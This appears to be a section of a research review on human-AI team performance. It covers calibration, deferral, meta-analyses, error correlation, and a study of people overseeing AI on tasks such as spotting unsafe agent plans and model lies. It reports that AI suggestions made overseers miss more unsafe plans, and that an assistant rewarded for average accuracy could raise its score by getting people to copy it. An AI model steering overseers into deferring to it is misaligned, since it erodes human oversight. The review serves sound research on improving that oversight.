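| Bansal and colleagues: team-utility loss | 0.1 to 24.7 points lower on real data | Payoff 0.019 to 0.075 lower on real data | Simulated |
| Wilder and colleagues: classifier trained with its rule for asking | Not reported overall | Average loss 0.03% to 38.9% lower, depending on task and network | Recorded answers |
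| Mahmood and colleagues: confidence weights | 6 points lower | 7 points higher | 130 real people |
| Amin and colleagues: two models | 12.7 points higher | 6.0 points higher | Simulated from real data |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues: inflated confidence display | Unchanged | 8.5 points higher on paintings, 1.7 on cities | 100 real people |
| *CollabLLM*: reward for the whole conversation | Not measured without a user | 10.4% less time, 17.6% more satisfaction | 201 real people |
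| Band and colleagues: reward for readers' forecasts | Not measured separately | Better calibrated forecasts, at least as accurate | Real |
| *ComplLLM*: reward for missing findings | Gives no answer of its own | 11 points higher | 232 real people |
| Kirchner and colleagues: solutions people can check | About 20 points lower than with training for correctness | Checking stayed as reliable as at the start | Real |

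In two rows of the table, Mahmood and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues, people benefited from a less accurate model. Training with the team-utility loss lowered accuracy the most, without benefiting the team.

Improving a human-AI team is easier than making it outperform the AI alone. Mahmood and colleagues' best team scored only 2 points higher than the standard AI alone, and Amin and colleagues' simulated team scored lower than the system that advised it.

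### When ordinary training is already enough

Suppose a model gives the true probability of every answer, as far as its information allows. In the team-utility setting, a rational user accepts the advice or solves the case alone, whichever pays more on average, so for each case

best possible payoff = the larger of (payoff from accepting the likeliest answer, payoff from solving)

The user already gets this payoff from the honest model. Retraining can change only the answer and the confidence figure. A less likely answer is worth less to the user who accepts it, and a distorted confidence figure either leaves the user's choice unchanged or leads them to the worse option.

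Log-loss is lowest when a model outputs the true probabilities, so ordinary training aims at the same model as training for the team. This also applies to deferral, because a system that can accurately estimate its own chance of being right and the person's can already send each case to whichever is more likely to be right.

Retraining for the team can therefore help in accept-or-solve decisions only when this ideal isn't met, for example because the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, there is too little data to learn them, or the person doesn't use them rationally. The argument also may not apply when people combine the advice with their own knowledge. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's example of 600 patients, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but a sensible doctor still could not use it well.

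### Testing the argument on small and large models

Wilder and colleagues' results mostly fit, since joint training helped small networks most. But when they doubled the hidden units of the larger galaxy network to 100, the average reduction in loss stayed at about 9% instead of shrinking further. They also point out that developers with limited data have to restrict a model's size to prevent overfitting, where the model memorises the training cases instead of learning a general pattern.

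Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer raised the average reduction from 0.03% to 1.7% for the largest network on the cancer images, and from 4.5% to 5.1% for the one-layer network. If the system had the true probabilities, unequal costs would change which cases it sends to a pathologist, but joint training would still add nothing. The gain is therefore weak evidence, from only 127 images, that the separately trained probabilities were wrong where the new costs made errors matter.

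Using a simple model does not guarantee a gain. Bansal and colleagues reduced their datasets to the two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff, which avoided both the flat regions and the faulty expected-utility formula. Compared with log-loss, the payoff was 0.068 higher on Scenario1, the dataset designed to produce a gain, and 0.034 higher on the artificial Moons data. On the real datasets, it was 0.007 higher for recidivism and 0.005 higher for hospital deaths, but 0.004 and 0.016 lower on the two credit datasets, where the search had overfitted.

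On real data, even these very simple classifiers had almost nothing to gain from training for the team. The experiment used only one set of costs and assumed a person who is always right, so there might be more to gain in other settings. A gain also requires that training can move the model's errors from cases where people accept its advice to cases where they don't.

Another result shows why a developer should check calibration before retraining. On Scenario1, a neural network trained with log-loss was right in nearly every case, yet the team's payoff was 0.854 instead of 1. People must have solved about 29% of the cases themselves because the network's confidence in those cases was below the 75% they required. Retraining raised the payoff to 0.911 but reduced accuracy by 10 points. Displaying at least 75% confidence for every answer would have raised the payoff to about 1 without changing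 accuracy.

Mahmood and colleagues' trial had two conditions that favour a gain from team training. The model was limited because the researchers had stopped training it early, and people overruled much of its good advice. The trial can't separate the effects of these two conditions. That matters to a developer who expects a better model soon, because people may still overrule the better model's good advice.

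### How teams compare with their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
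|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together were less accurate than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird images correctly on their own and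 90% with the AI. They correctly sorted only 55% of hotel reviews into real and fake on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved alone.

Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments divided a task into parts and assigned them to the person or the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. It shows how hard it is for a team to beat its better member, but it doesn't show whether team training would help, because it did not compare training objectives.

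People in these experiments also had little opportunity to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only 10 had conditions where people saw the right answer after each case, and the typical experiment had 30 trials and no practice. The average effect on team performance, compared with the better member alone, was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither differed reliably from zero.

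The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice. The effect was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48) with both. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. But objectives such as predictable errors and compatible updates depend on people learning where a model fails, so an experiment without feedback can't test them fairly.

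### How much the errors may overlap

Cases that both the person and the AI get wrong limit what even perfect choices between their answers can achieve. If the person errs with probability e and the AI with probability e′, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = e × e′ + ρ × √( e(1 − e) × e′(1 − e′) )

Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases, so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would be 96% accurate. That limit falls to 89.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and to 83.2% if the correlation is 0.8.

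It is unrealistic to expect a team to choose perfectly between its members' answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) therefore considers rules that use only the two members' answers and their confidence. It describes a threshold for the correlation between the members' errors, above which no such rule can beat the better member. For yes-or-no questions, the threshold is roughly the accuracy of either member. For K possible answers, it is roughly that accuracy divided by √(K − 1).

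They tested the threshold on 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers. The 2,153 pairs below it gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

The claim of impossibility is harder to accept. For two members with equal accuracy a, the paper's formula gives a correlation threshold of a²/(1 − a), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%, and no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say the formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%, yet they apply the simpler rule to people who are right 80% of the time. They also say that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but their threshold rises with accuracy. In their own model of confidence, two equally good members could gain a little at any correlation below 1, because averaging two noisy signals cancels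 some of the noise. The test results support the weaker conclusion that teams gain less when their members' errors overlap more. None of this applies when two members discuss a problem and reach an answer that neither had before.

A person often doesn't know how good the AI is, which makes overlap more damaging. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when someone can use an AI's estimates and be sure of not doing worse than alone. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain in their basic model requires

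largest plausible shared error < least plausible signal × noise share

Here the shared error is the covariance of the person's errors with the AI's, or how far they move together. The signal is the covariance of the AI's estimates with the truth, and the noise share is the fraction of the variation in the person's estimates that comes from error. If the signal is at least 0.5 and the noise share is 0.3, the shared error has to be below 0.15. For a more skilled person with a noise share of 0.1, it has to be below 0.05. If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any guaranteed positive signal is enough.

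Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, a model from 2025. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on future events is unavoidable. If an event is as unpredictable as a coin toss, two forecasters who both say 50% will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

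They also prompted the model to correct people's likely errors or to reason differently from them. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it increased the model's own squared error by 23% but reduced the combined forecast's error by 4%, so the less accurate AI was a slightly better partner. Because prompts so rarely achieved this, Byun and Wilder call for training objectives that reward complementary information directly.

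### A study of people overseeing AI

In the largest recent measurement, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe, whether a model is lying or whether a statement is true. Three or more people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

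Two measures describe what the human answers could add:

- Opportunity is the share of items where the people are right and the AI is wrong.
- Risk is the share where the people are wrong and the AI is right.

Anthropic's Sonnet model alone was right on 65.3% of items, and people without help were right on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Someone who always chose the right source when at least one was right would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In general, perfect choices improve on the more accurate source by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

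The researchers could not find a way to make those choices. They tried several rules for choosing between the answers, across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The confidence signals were too weak a guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, and the figure was 64% when the signal was agreement among the people.

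Shi and colleagues trained a rule on which source had been right, as in learning to defer, for a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 794 training questions. This helped only a little. The rule beat both sources on two of eight datasets, by 3.8 and 0.8 points. The study did not test whether retraining the model itself to suit the people would help.

They also tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini model divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first kind and from 62.5% to 64.5% with the second.

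These changes are small, but people's accuracy fell sharply on items that the AI model got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. People also caught fewer of the unsafe plans, 81.2% with the suggestions and 84.9% with the divided task, compared with 89.7% without help.

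Having a right answer among the suggestions often didn't help people. On the lie-detection items where Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion chose the right one. In the divided task, people mostly reviewed work the AI had already done. On cultural-knowledge questions, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts.

The researchers did not record random assignment to conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results. The AI answers used for comparison came from the models working alone, sometimes with a web search that the assistants lacked, so Sonnet's advice was not always wrong on the items it got wrong alone. The opportunity also partly reflects the choice of tasks, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute.

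### Which accuracy to train for

The results for Gemini show the problem with rewarding an assistant for raising people's average accuracy. The figures in the first and last rows below are derived from the reported ones.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where Gemini was right | 78% | 89% |
| People's accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% | 64.5% |
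| Accuracy if someone always chose the right source | 76.6% | 71% |

People became more accurate overall, but they were right less often on the items Gemini got wrong. Only their accuracy on those items affects the last row, because Gemini had already given the right answer on all the others.

In the extreme case, an assistant that got people to copy Sonnet every time would raise their accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3% and increase the reward, but the opportunity would fall to zero. Copying is often the easiest way to raise average accuracy because the AI is right on most items, but it can never make the team more accurate than the AI.

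Rewarding corrections and penalising new mistakes equally would not solve this, because it would favour the same assistant as rewarding average accuracy. The share of items people correct minus the share they spoil equals their average accuracy minus the AI's. People's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong is a better target, because those are the only items on which they can outperform it. This target needs a safeguard, because on yes-or-no questions someone who always contradicted the AI would correct all its errors but get everything else wrong. A developer could set a minimum accuracy for the items the AI gets right. The developer would also have to define the AI's errors using a fixed version of the model, or the target would change during training.

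In Shi and colleagues' combined system, people's accuracy mattered more on items the AI got wrong than on items it got right. The system kept the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so most of what people had gained on items the AI got right made no difference. Much of the harm on the AI's errors remained, and the system was 7.2 points less accurate on those items when people had the three suggestions than when they had no help.

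When a person makes the final decision, average accuracy is still the right measure of the result, but the team beats the AI alone only if people correct more of its answers than they make wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest either showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict or asking for their judgement before giving advice. Showing evidence without a verdict led to more appropriate reliance on the AI in an earlier fact-checking study.

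### What stronger AI does to the room for gain

One view is that people have less room to improve on an AI's answers as the AI gets more accurate. A person can correct only the cases the AI gets wrong, so they can raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 98% of the time by at most 2 percentage points. Rare errors are also hard to correct without spoiling right answers. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers from an AI that is 80% accurate, the reviewer corrects 160 and spoils 40. With an AI that is 98% accurate, the same reviewer corrects 16 and spoils 49.

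*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people who don't notice that the AI's information overlaps with their own. A weak AI can make them perform worse, and above some level of ability the AI does better without them. The team beats both the person and the AI alone only between these levels, and more overlap narrows that range. Shi and colleagues ran into the upper limit when choosing their tasks. They considered more than forty datasets, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that AI already scored close to the maximum.

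The case for changing the loss is also weaker when the model is stronger. If a model is flexible and has plenty of data, the capacity argument leaves only one reason to change the loss, which is that people don't use good probabilities well.

The opposing view is that people move on to harder tasks as AI improves, and still make different mistakes from the AI on those tasks. On Shi and colleagues' tasks, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's was 0.60. On test items, always choosing the correct answer when either one gave it would give 78% to 79% accuracy for a person and a model, and 74.9% for the two models. A second model was therefore a poorer source of corrections than people were, even though it was about as accurate.

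In *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, Jain (2025) argues that human-AI teams disappoint because developers train language models to produce good answers alone. Rewarding models for questioning an expert's reasoning and revising it with the expert would, he argues, give teams new room to improve. The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

The two views partly concern different tasks. The room for gains shrinks on any fixed task as the AI approaches perfect accuracy, but new tasks can provide more as long as people can still recognise some of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish what happens with AI that surpasses people. They suggest such AI may have to supply evidence, tests or smaller steps that let people check answers they could not have produced themselves.
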